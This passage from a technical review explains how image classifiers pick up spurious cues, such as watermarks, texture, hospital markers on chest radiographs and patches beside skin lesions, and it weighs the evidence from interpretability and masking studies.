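A *Matryoshka* autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct the activations from only the first few features in its list, using several different cutoffs. This encourages the early features to represent general concepts instead of splitting one concept into many narrow ones. Even with this version, 42% of the classes had no feature above the fairly low threshold. The result also depends on the network. With Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, only 9% of the classes had a feature that reached the threshold.

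On pictures of fish, the same method recovered 7 of 10 body parts by this standard, and it recovered common parts more reliably than rare ones. An audit could therefore miss a watermark, which may occur in few pictures and cover few patches.

Beattie and colleagues also ranked features by how well they separated lookalike butterflies of two species. They took each feature's highest value in a picture and computed 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For each of three pairs of butterflies, the top feature matched a trait that biologists already used to tell the two apart, such as the position of a red patch. An expert among the researchers judged that 60 to 100% of the top five features matched such traits.

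An auditor could look for shortcuts by ranking features in the same way. If a watermark appeared mostly on pictures of one species, its feature should also rank high, and a person would then have to recognise it as unwanted. But this ranking measures only how features vary with the class, so it would show which features the network encodes without showing whether a classifier relies on them.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

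Chen and colleagues tried to detect spurious cues automatically from the connections between features. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict what later parts of a vision transformer will compute instead of reconstructing the current activations. They used these to build a *concept circuit*, a diagram of features linked by connections that show how strongly one feature affects another.

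The strength of a connection comes from the transcoder's weights. If one feature adds (2, 1) to the activations and a later feature detects the direction (1, 3), the connection has a weight of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. A large weight may mean little if the two features are never active together, so for the circuit, the researchers multiply the weight by how often both are active. If both are active 10% of the time, the weight of 5 becomes 0.5.

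The researchers tested the circuits on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the values of the ten most strongly connected features for each class with their averages. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% for CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, and from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. Replacing random features had little effect on accuracy. Several features together can therefore strongly affect a model's accuracy, even though suppressing single features never changed the aircraft classifier's predictions.

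The search for spurious cues has two steps:

1. For a class such as "hummingbird", find the feature with the most influence on its logit.
2. Among the features connected to it, look for those with a high weight that are rarely active together with it in pictures of the class.

The idea is that such a feature strongly affects the answer but isn't a regular part of the object. The pictures come from three collections to reduce the influence of habits shared by one collection's photographers. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the search found graffiti as a cue for "freight car" and bird feeders as a cue for "hummingbird". Both match cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found in ImageNet by another method.

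These two examples are the only evidence for the search. Chen and colleagues don't report how many flagged features were really spurious or how many known shortcuts the search missed. They also didn't add graffiti or bird feeders to other pictures to see whether the answers changed. The search would miss a watermark that appeared on most pictures of a class in all three collections, and it could flag a legitimate part that is rarely visible.

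When the researchers build the circuit, they treat a high weight between features that are rarely active together as possible interference, but in the search they treat a similar pattern as a sign of a spurious cue. Although the two calculations use different sets of pictures, some flagged features could still be interference.

Ranking the features requires no human judgement, but a person has to look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly to see that it represents graffiti. Chen and colleagues list this manual naming as a limitation.

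They measured success more fully in a related experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of the waterbirds shown on land. The researchers built one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds, then replaced each feature found in only one circuit with its average value. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 71%. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder gave 53%, and replacing random features gave 22%.

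Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Chen and colleagues don't report results for birds on water, so part of the gain could come from the classifier predicting "waterbird" more often in general. The experiment also required pictures sorted by background, so it doesn't show that the search can find and correct an unknown cue.

### Another random seed, other features

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so training it again on the same activations with a different seed produces a different set of features. A "watermark feature" might therefore reflect one training run of the autoencoder more than the network under study.

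Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether features from different runs at least have the same effect. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. Each feature in one autoencoder received a partner in another, chosen so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. Li removed the feature, then separately its partner, and compared how the network's output changed:

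error = |second change − first change|² / |first change|²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, if the first removal changes the output by (4, 0) and the second by (3, 1), the error is (1 + 1) / 16 = 0.125, so the pair passes.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
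| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

No pair passed when Li used autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. The matches are therefore not due to chance, but the objection holds for many features, including most of those in the middle layers of DINOv2.

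A feature may fail because it corresponds to several features in another run. Li tested this by replacing the partner with a weighted combination of features, which raised the number of passes only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. This splitting therefore explains few of the failures.

An auditor can train several autoencoders and prioritize features whose effects recur across them. This filters out features that appear by chance in a single run, but it doesn't show that a feature is important. The error is relative to the size of the first change, so two features that both barely affect the output can still pass.

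## Texture and shape: cues that occupy the same pixels as the object

A watermark occupies its own part of an image, so a heat map can at least locate it, and an experimenter can paste it in or edit it out. But the texture of a cat's fur and the shape of the cat occupy the same pixels, so a heat map that highlights the cat, however sharp, can't show whether the network used the fur, the outline or both.

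Texture is also harder to judge than a watermark. Fur is part of what "cat" means, so it is a semantic cue. But a network that depends on fur may fail on a drawing or statue of a cat, which a person would recognise at once. Researchers have tried to separate texture from shape by changing one and keeping the other, but they still disagree about the results.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks and people on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse, but such pictures look so unlike photographs that unfamiliarity alone could explain the failures. They therefore turned to *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They made these by applying style transfer, which repaints one picture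 with the surface patterns of another, to 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 classes.

They made 1,280 images and left out the 80 in which both cues came from the same class. For the rest, they computed the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network assigns 200 of the 1,200 images to the shape's class, 600 to the texture's class and 400 to some other class. Its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%, because the calculation excludes the 400 images assigned to other classes.

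| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People still showed a substantial shape bias even when told to ignore the shape and choose the texture. The networks' preference for texture was weaker in a control experiment that used silhouettes filled with texture, so the strength of the preference depends partly on how the images are made.

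To find out where the preference comes from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which makes texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet pictures does little to encourage it. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary pictures. When the researchers trained and tested it on repainted pictures, the figure was 10%.

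Geirhos and colleagues also found that training on a mix of ordinary and repainted pictures made the network more robust to noise, fog and other distortions, which they attributed to its use of shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that repainting helps because it makes the training pictures more varied, and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. The original results are consistent with this. The network trained only on repainted pictures had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary one, but its average error score over 15 distortions was no better (77.3 against 76.7, where lower is better). Training on the mix lowered the score to 69.3. The comparison is imperfect because the network trained only on repainted pictures was also less accurate on undistorted photographs.

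### Preferring a cue and needing it

A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet still classify correctly when the texture is removed. Suppose a cat's fur adds 3 to the "cat" logit, its outline adds 2, and the strongest other class has a logit of 1. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 and "cat" gets 2, so the network predicts "elephant". If all classes work like this, the shape bias is 0%. But if we smooth away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still has the highest logit, 2 against 1.

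Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that removal is the better test of what a network relies on. They also have three objections to the cue-conflict images:

- The texture pictures contain colours and pieces of outline as well as texture.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background too, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does.
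- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

In their own test, they weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 classes and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted *local shape*, their term for the shapes of parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale.

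| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but only 28% on images with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that modern training reduces this reliance.

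This contradicts the earlier study less than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that networks use local textures instead of *overall* shape, and the ResNet-50 with basic training did keep 83% of its accuracy when its pictures were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. The two teams also use "texture" differently. For Geirhos and colleagues, a picture crowded with bottles is a bottle texture, even though every bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count much of that as local shape. Both studies are therefore consistent with a network that recognises small, distinctive pieces of an object and makes little use of how they are arranged.

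The cues the networks relied on also varied with the subject of the images. Networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced. Relying on texture is sensible for these images, because a field or a residential area has no typical outline. Several networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

### Whether the two kinds of damage are equal

The comparison between 28% and 80% is fair only if both changes destroy about the same amount of useful information. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, however, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid lowered the measures of shape to 18% of their original value, while the smoothing filter lowered the measures of texture only to 52%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which the researchers acknowledge may affect a network in ways unrelated to shape.

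Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of pattern measurements that doesn't depend on any of the tested networks. They then calculated J, the scatter between classes divided by the scatter within them, much as Anders and colleagues did for clusters of heat maps. The damage is

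damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues compared changes with similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from reduced texture than from disrupted shape, the reverse of the ranking by Burgert and colleagues.

But Jiang and colleagues also changed how they disrupted each cue, blurring the pictures instead of using the edge-sparing filter and warping them instead of shuffling pieces. At one typical setting, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. The reversal may therefore come partly from the new alterations. Blurring also softens outlines, so it doesn't test texture alone. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and pictures they tested.

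Burgert and colleagues have shown that a network's preference in cue-conflict images doesn't establish how much it needs texture in ordinary photographs. Their stronger claim, that local shape matters more than texture, depends on the method used to damage each cue. The original observation that these networks usually choose texture when the cues disagree still holds.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

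The score itself has problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network with 80% and 20%. A rising score may only mean that the network has become worse at recognising textures.

They also found that most cue-conflict images are hard to recognise at all. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available as answers, convolutional networks named the shape's class for 4% of the images on average and the texture's class for 21%. With only the test's own classes available, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the smaller set, so it depends heavily on which answers are permitted.

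Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for each cue. The shape pictures come from classes with a distinctive shape, such as clocks, and the texture pictures from classes with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries. They scored the network by the rank it gave the correct class, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score for the two cues, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues about equally well when each is at its most informative, but not which cue it uses to recognize a cat.

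*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests the use of overall shape more directly. It uses pairs of generated pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged in one picture as a wolf, for example, and in the other as an elephant. A network gets a point for a pair only if it recognises both pictures, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Training on repainted pictures raised the shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score. Of two vision transformers with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on ImageNet's labels recognised both pictures in 24% of the pairs, while SigLIP, which learned from pictures and text, did so in 78%.

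### Larger vision models

Models trained on text as well as pictures tend to have a higher shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. When asked to choose the class from a list, most models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. Rewording the question could shift one model's score from 49% to 72%, so the score doesn't measure only the visual part of the model. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 92% to 99% for three image generators used as classifiers, about the same as for people.

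A model with a high shape bias may still need texture. *BareBones* (2026) found that the accuracy of openly available vision-language models dropped sharply when they were given only silhouettes, and that larger models did no better. A silhouette also lacks the contours inside an object, so the drop isn't due to missing texture alone.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models with a related conflict, using images that combine the coarse patterns of one picture with the fine detail of another. People chose the object in the coarse patterns 80% of the time, while the four models reported in detail did so 42 to 60% of the time. These models therefore still weigh visual cues differently from people, though the test isn't another measurement of shape bias, because fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as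 texture. Asking the models to attend to one kind of detail changed their choices by at most 15 percentage points.

### Heat maps for single channels

All of these tests require altered pictures. *Concept relevance propagation*, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, instead tries to separate overlapping cues in the heat map of an unaltered picture. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network to the pixels. At a chosen layer, the program keeps the relevance of selected channels and sets the rest to zero before it continues:

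Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

The only new term is mⱼ, which is 1 for a selected channel and 0 for any other. Suppose a fur channel has a relevance of 5 and an outline channel has a relevance of 3. Suppose also that one pixel on the cat's edge supplied 60% of the fur channel's input and 50% of the outline channel's. An ordinary map gives this pixel a relevance of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The map for the fur channel gives it 3, and the map for the outline channel gives it 1.5.

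Each map shows where in the image a channel's evidence is. To work out what that evidence is, a person looks at other pictures in which the same channel was highly relevant. Achtibat and colleagues select these pictures by relevance rather than activation, because a channel can activate strongly without contributing to the classifier's answer.

In one example, a network correctly identified a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary heat map mainly marked the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. In the separate maps, channels for red spots and black eyes marked the head, and two channels for dots marked the body. The dots were the most relevant feature, which the ordinary map did not suggest. To confirm that the network relies on the dots, one would have to smooth them out while keeping the bird's outline and colours.

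Another example shows why such a test is needed. The researchers found channels that responded to the white lettering on a watermarked picture of a safe, and switched off the 20 most relevant ones, one by one. The watermark channels supported the answer "safe" but weren't decisive. One of them also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could make the classifier worse at recognising other classes.

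The method did help people judge whether a network used a known cue. In a study with 25 participants per method, people judged whether a black border had influenced a network's answer. With the new maps and example pictures, they noticed the influence in 89% of cases, compared with 75% for the next best method. But when the border had no influence, they said it did in 27% of cases.

The clearest limit is that channels can be polysemantic. *PURE* (2024) describes a neuron that responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes, and a heat map for that neuron would mix the two. *PURE* separates them by grouping pictures according to which earlier neurons contributed to the response. Even a cleaner channel for "dots" could be responding to their shape, their spacing or their contrast with the feathers around them.

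## Hospital markers in chest radiographs and coloured patches in skin images

A chest radiograph (chest X-ray) contains details besides the patient's lungs that can be correlated with disease. Technicians place a metal letter in a corner to mark the left or right side, scanners from different makers give different contrast, and patients too ill to travel to the radiology department are X-rayed with a portable machine. Networks trained to detect pneumonia and COVID-19 have used such cues, and some still classified radiographs well when researchers covered the lungs in the images.

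### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, to detect pneumonia, and measured its AUC on radiographs held back from training.

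| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on radiographs from NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on radiographs from the other hospital than on those from their own. The differences for Indiana are less certain because its radiographs include only 39 cases of pneumonia.

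The 0.931 looks odd because the same network reached only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai pictures were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, roughly 90% of the pneumonia pictures and 20% of the others in the combined test set come from Mount Sinai. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives all Mount Sinai pictures one score and all NIH pictures a lower one. If we pair each pneumonia picture with each of the others, the pneumonia picture scores higher in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pairs. In another 26%, both pictures come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUC is then about 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a program on the actual data.

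A network could do this only if it could recognise the hospital. One trained to do so correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH pictures, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Heat maps marked the metal letters strongly, but the letters were not the only cue. On average, 36 of the 49 positions in the last layer of filters were each enough to identify an NIH picture with at least 95% certainty. Each position draws on a large part of the picture, so the cues weren't necessarily everywhere, but cropping out the letters probably wouldn't have hidden the hospital.

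Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network learned to tell whether Mount Sinai's portable radiographs came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they checked the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so here too a network could use signs of the machine to help predict the diagnosis.

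These networks were trained to recognise the hospital or department, so their success shows only that the images contain the cue. To test whether a pneumonia network would use it, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
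|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new pictures from the same two hospitals, but it did no better on pictures from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks relied on the hospital of origin, but it doesn't show which property of the pictures they used to identify it. To find that out, the researchers would have had to change individual properties, as Pfungst did with the posture of the horse's questioner.

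### COVID-19 pictures from one source, healthy lungs from another

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, many researchers took all their COVID-19 radiographs from one collection and all the others from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. Some of the differences were obvious. Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, cite a review that found 16 papers that used children's radiographs as the comparison group.

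In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) rebuilt this situation to see what such networks learn. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 radiographs, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 NIH radiographs from before the pandemic. The second seemed safer because both of its parts came from the Valencia region of Spain.

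DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset used in training, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. They lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the drop wasn't just due to infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

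For comparison, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on radiographs from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The patients differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an AUC above 0.99 was implausibly high.

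DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues with attribution maps, using a variant of Integrated Gradients that compares each image with many real radiographs instead of a single black image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters labelling the left and right sides, arrows added for publication, the image edges and the diaphragm.

The researchers then trained two image-generating networks, in a method called CycleGAN. One network, G, alters a negative radiograph until it looks like one from the COVID-19 collection, and the other, F, does the reverse. A further pair of networks judges whether the results look real. Training also penalises the total pixel difference

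‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁

between a picture x and the same picture after conversion in both directions, which discourages changes that F cannot undo. The generated pictures had cloudier lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but often also had different letters and different brightness at the borders.

CycleGAN learns from the two sets of pictures without using the classifiers, so the generated pictures alone show only how the sets differ. When the researchers gave these pictures to the classifiers, the classifiers reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The classifiers must therefore have relied on something that CycleGAN had changed, but that could have been the lungs, the letters or the borders.

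To test the letters alone, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative radiograph and measured the effect in log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%. The letter from the positive picture raised the negative picture's score from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size, swapped as a control, raised it more. The letter from the negative picture lowered the positive picture's score from 10.00 to 4.37, so the network still gave a COVID-19 probability of nearly 99%. Moving the shoulders in a negative picture to its upper corners, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the score by more than random patches usually did. These figures come from individual pictures and don't show how many diagnoses depend on the letters.

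DeGrave and colleagues also warn that even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Even at new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the test.

### Covering the lungs

A simpler test is to hide the part of the picture where the disease should be visible. According to *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (2021), if the data are unbiased, the AUC should fall towards 0.5 as more of the lungs is hidden.

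Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could tell apart four public X-ray collections, one of which was the usual source of COVID-19 pictures. They shrank each picture until its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central 300 by 300 pixel square and trained AlexNet to recognise which collection the picture came from. It distinguished the COVID-19 collection from each of the other three with an AUC of 0.93 or higher. A network trained to detect COVID-19 on such data could therefore do very well with almost no view of the lungs.

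*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (2021) made the same point with diagnoses as the labels. Removing everything except the lungs lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 2%. Removing the lungs instead and retraining barely changed the accuracy, and in some cases the network did better than one that saw only the lungs.

In both experiments, the networks trained on pictures without lungs, so they had to use what was left. The results show that the cue is in the images, but a network trained on whole radiographs might still use the lungs. Haynes and colleagues therefore covered the lungs only after training. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet depended more on areas outside the lungs than networks pre-trained on other chest radiographs, and lost more accuracy on new datasets. Summarising the result in *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma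 (2026) write that covering the lungs had no effect on COVID-19 classification for certain ImageNet-trained networks.

Covering the lungs gives stronger evidence than a heat map because it tests the network's answers directly. A heat map can mark a conspicuous letter even if the network never learned to use it, as the watermarked cats and dogs showed. If the answers remain correct with the lungs covered, information outside the lungs must be sufficient to produce them. The test doesn't identify that information or rule out that the network also uses the lungs when they are visible.

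### Radiographs and eye photographs in 2025

The COVID-19 collections were unusually bad, so newer data might not have the same problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) gives some support for this. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes of COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals put together. The method only looks for certain shortcuts, though, so those three collections may still contain others.

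In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran the covering test on 93,203 radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection less studied than the American ones. They trained DenseNet-121 to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For every condition, networks trained on whole radiographs did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs.

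Part of this performance may come from medically relevant information, since the heart remains visible when only the lungs are blacked out and the outline of the black area reveals the shape of the lungs. The researchers therefore also blacked out the whole rectangle around the lungs. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each condition. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts alone don't account for the result. A radiology resident who looked at pictures without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases.

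On NIH radiographs, the networks trained on images without the lungs or the rectangle around them did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58. What they had learned was mostly specific to PadChest. But networks trained on whole images also did poorly on the NIH radiographs, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

In the same test, a network that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina seemed to rely on the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease. Without the disc, it did no better than guessing. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in one class only, the AUC of a network trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0. This network responded to the size of the area rather than the proportions *within* the disc, which doctors judge. A heat map that marked the disc would have looked reasonable despite this problem.

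Sourget and colleagues used new data but the same network design as Zech's team in 2018. They point out that the robustness of transformers and vision-language models to shortcuts had been studied only on natural images. The 2026 experiment with a vision transformer's attention heads did not establish whether text in the corner of a radiograph changed the diagnosis. There is therefore good evidence that the problem persists in convolutional networks, but only limited evidence for newer designs. However, a newer design would not remove the cues from the data. The problem also occurs with audio. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on recordings from five collections of clinical speech, and those given only the silent parts often did as well as those given the full recordings.

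### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Anders and colleagues, who found the Chinese characters on the "carton" pictures, also searched ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and found coloured patches next to some of the lesions. A patch is a clearer case than most cues in radiographs because it is not part of the lesion.

How much harm such a cue does depends on the class it accompanies. Suppose patches appear mainly beside harmless moles, and a network has learned to add 2 to the "harmless" logit when it detects one. A melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, gets a logit of 3 for "melanoma" and 2 for "harmless", so the network classifies it correctly. With a patch beside it, the "harmless" logit rises to 4 and the network misses the cancer. For harmless moles, the patch only makes a correct answer more certain, so that class looks easy in an ordinary test, while the errors fall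 on melanomas. One would have to paste patches onto pictures of melanomas to detect these errors.

### Symbols planted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly how often natural cues agree with the label. So in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) added artificial ones. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions and stamped the symbols on radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a collection that includes the radiologists' written reports. On average, 81% of the training images got the symbols of all the conditions the patient had, 9% got the symbols of all the conditions the patient did not have, and 10% got none.

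The researchers trained one network on the labels and another, like CLIP, to match each radiograph with its report. The second classified radiographs by comparing them with typical reports for each condition. They then fine-tuned both networks on a small set of CheXpert radiographs without symbols. They tested both on 234 other CheXpert radiographs in three versions: without symbols, with a condition's symbol on the radiograph of every patient who had it (helpful), and with the symbol on the radiograph of every patient who did not (misleading).

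| Network trained with symbols | No symbols | Helpful symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Labels, then fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Reports, then fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.001 means that healthy patients with the symbol almost always got higher scores than sick patients without it. The same network reached 0.872 on pictures without symbols, slightly more than a network trained without symbols (0.866). It had learned to recognise the conditions, but the symbol affected its scores more than the signs of disease did. A test on pictures without symbols would not have revealed this.

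Palepu and Beam conclude that training on reports reduces reliance on the shortcut. The table supports this, but less strongly than its last row alone would. Before fine-tuning, the network trained on reports also ranked most pairs the wrong way round when the symbols were misleading. This makes sense because a report names the conditions, so a symbol that indicates a condition also helps the network match an image to its report.

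The large difference after fine-tuning may have another cause, which is that only one network got a new last layer. The network trained on labels kept its class weights, including those that linked the symbols to the conditions. The other network's new last layer trained only on pictures without symbols. Such pictures provide little training signal to change how a network responds to a symbol, as with the text detectors that survived fine-tuning on CheXpert. Giving both networks a new last layer would have made the comparison fairer.

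### When a chest tube counts as evidence

A planted symbol is clearly spurious, but many cues in real radiographs are harder to classify. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube to let the air out. Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in NIH radiographs labelled "pneumothorax". The tube is a result of the diagnosis, and it is often easier to see than the trapped air.

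Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax in a hospital's archive have a chest tube. A network that detects only tubes finds 80 of these patients, which is useful for a researcher collecting past cases. In the emergency department, where new patients don't have tubes yet, it finds none. Whether the tube is a spurious cue therefore depends on what people use the network for. Testing at another hospital wouldn't show whether the network is suitable for emergency use, because doctors there use tubes too. A better test would include only patients without a tube.

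Sourget and colleagues describe a similar case, in which their network used one patient's pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. The two are correlated, though neither causes the other, and the network used the heart as well. A portable X-ray machine is a subtler example, because its use indicates that a doctor thought the patient too ill to be moved. A network that raises its pneumonia score for images from portable machines may be right more often at many hospitals, but the score partly reflects a judgement the doctor has already made.

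Some markings may help a network interpret the anatomy correctly. The heart looks larger when the X-rays pass through the chest from the front than from the back. The radiology resident in Sourget's study often lacked this information, and said of one picture that the diagnosis would depend heavily on it. A network that infers the direction from text on the picture could use it to correct its estimate of the heart's size. Erasing all text from the radiographs would remove the hospital's marks, but could also make the network worse at recognising an enlarged heart.

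## Written text and logos in models trained without class labels

The pneumonia networks started from a network trained on ImageNet's class labels. Many classifiers now start from a general image model trained without class labels, such as CLIP or DINOv2. If such a model responds strongly to writing in pictures, this can affect every classifier built on it, whether the classifier sorts trucks or diagnoses COVID-19.

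### Building a classifier on a general image model

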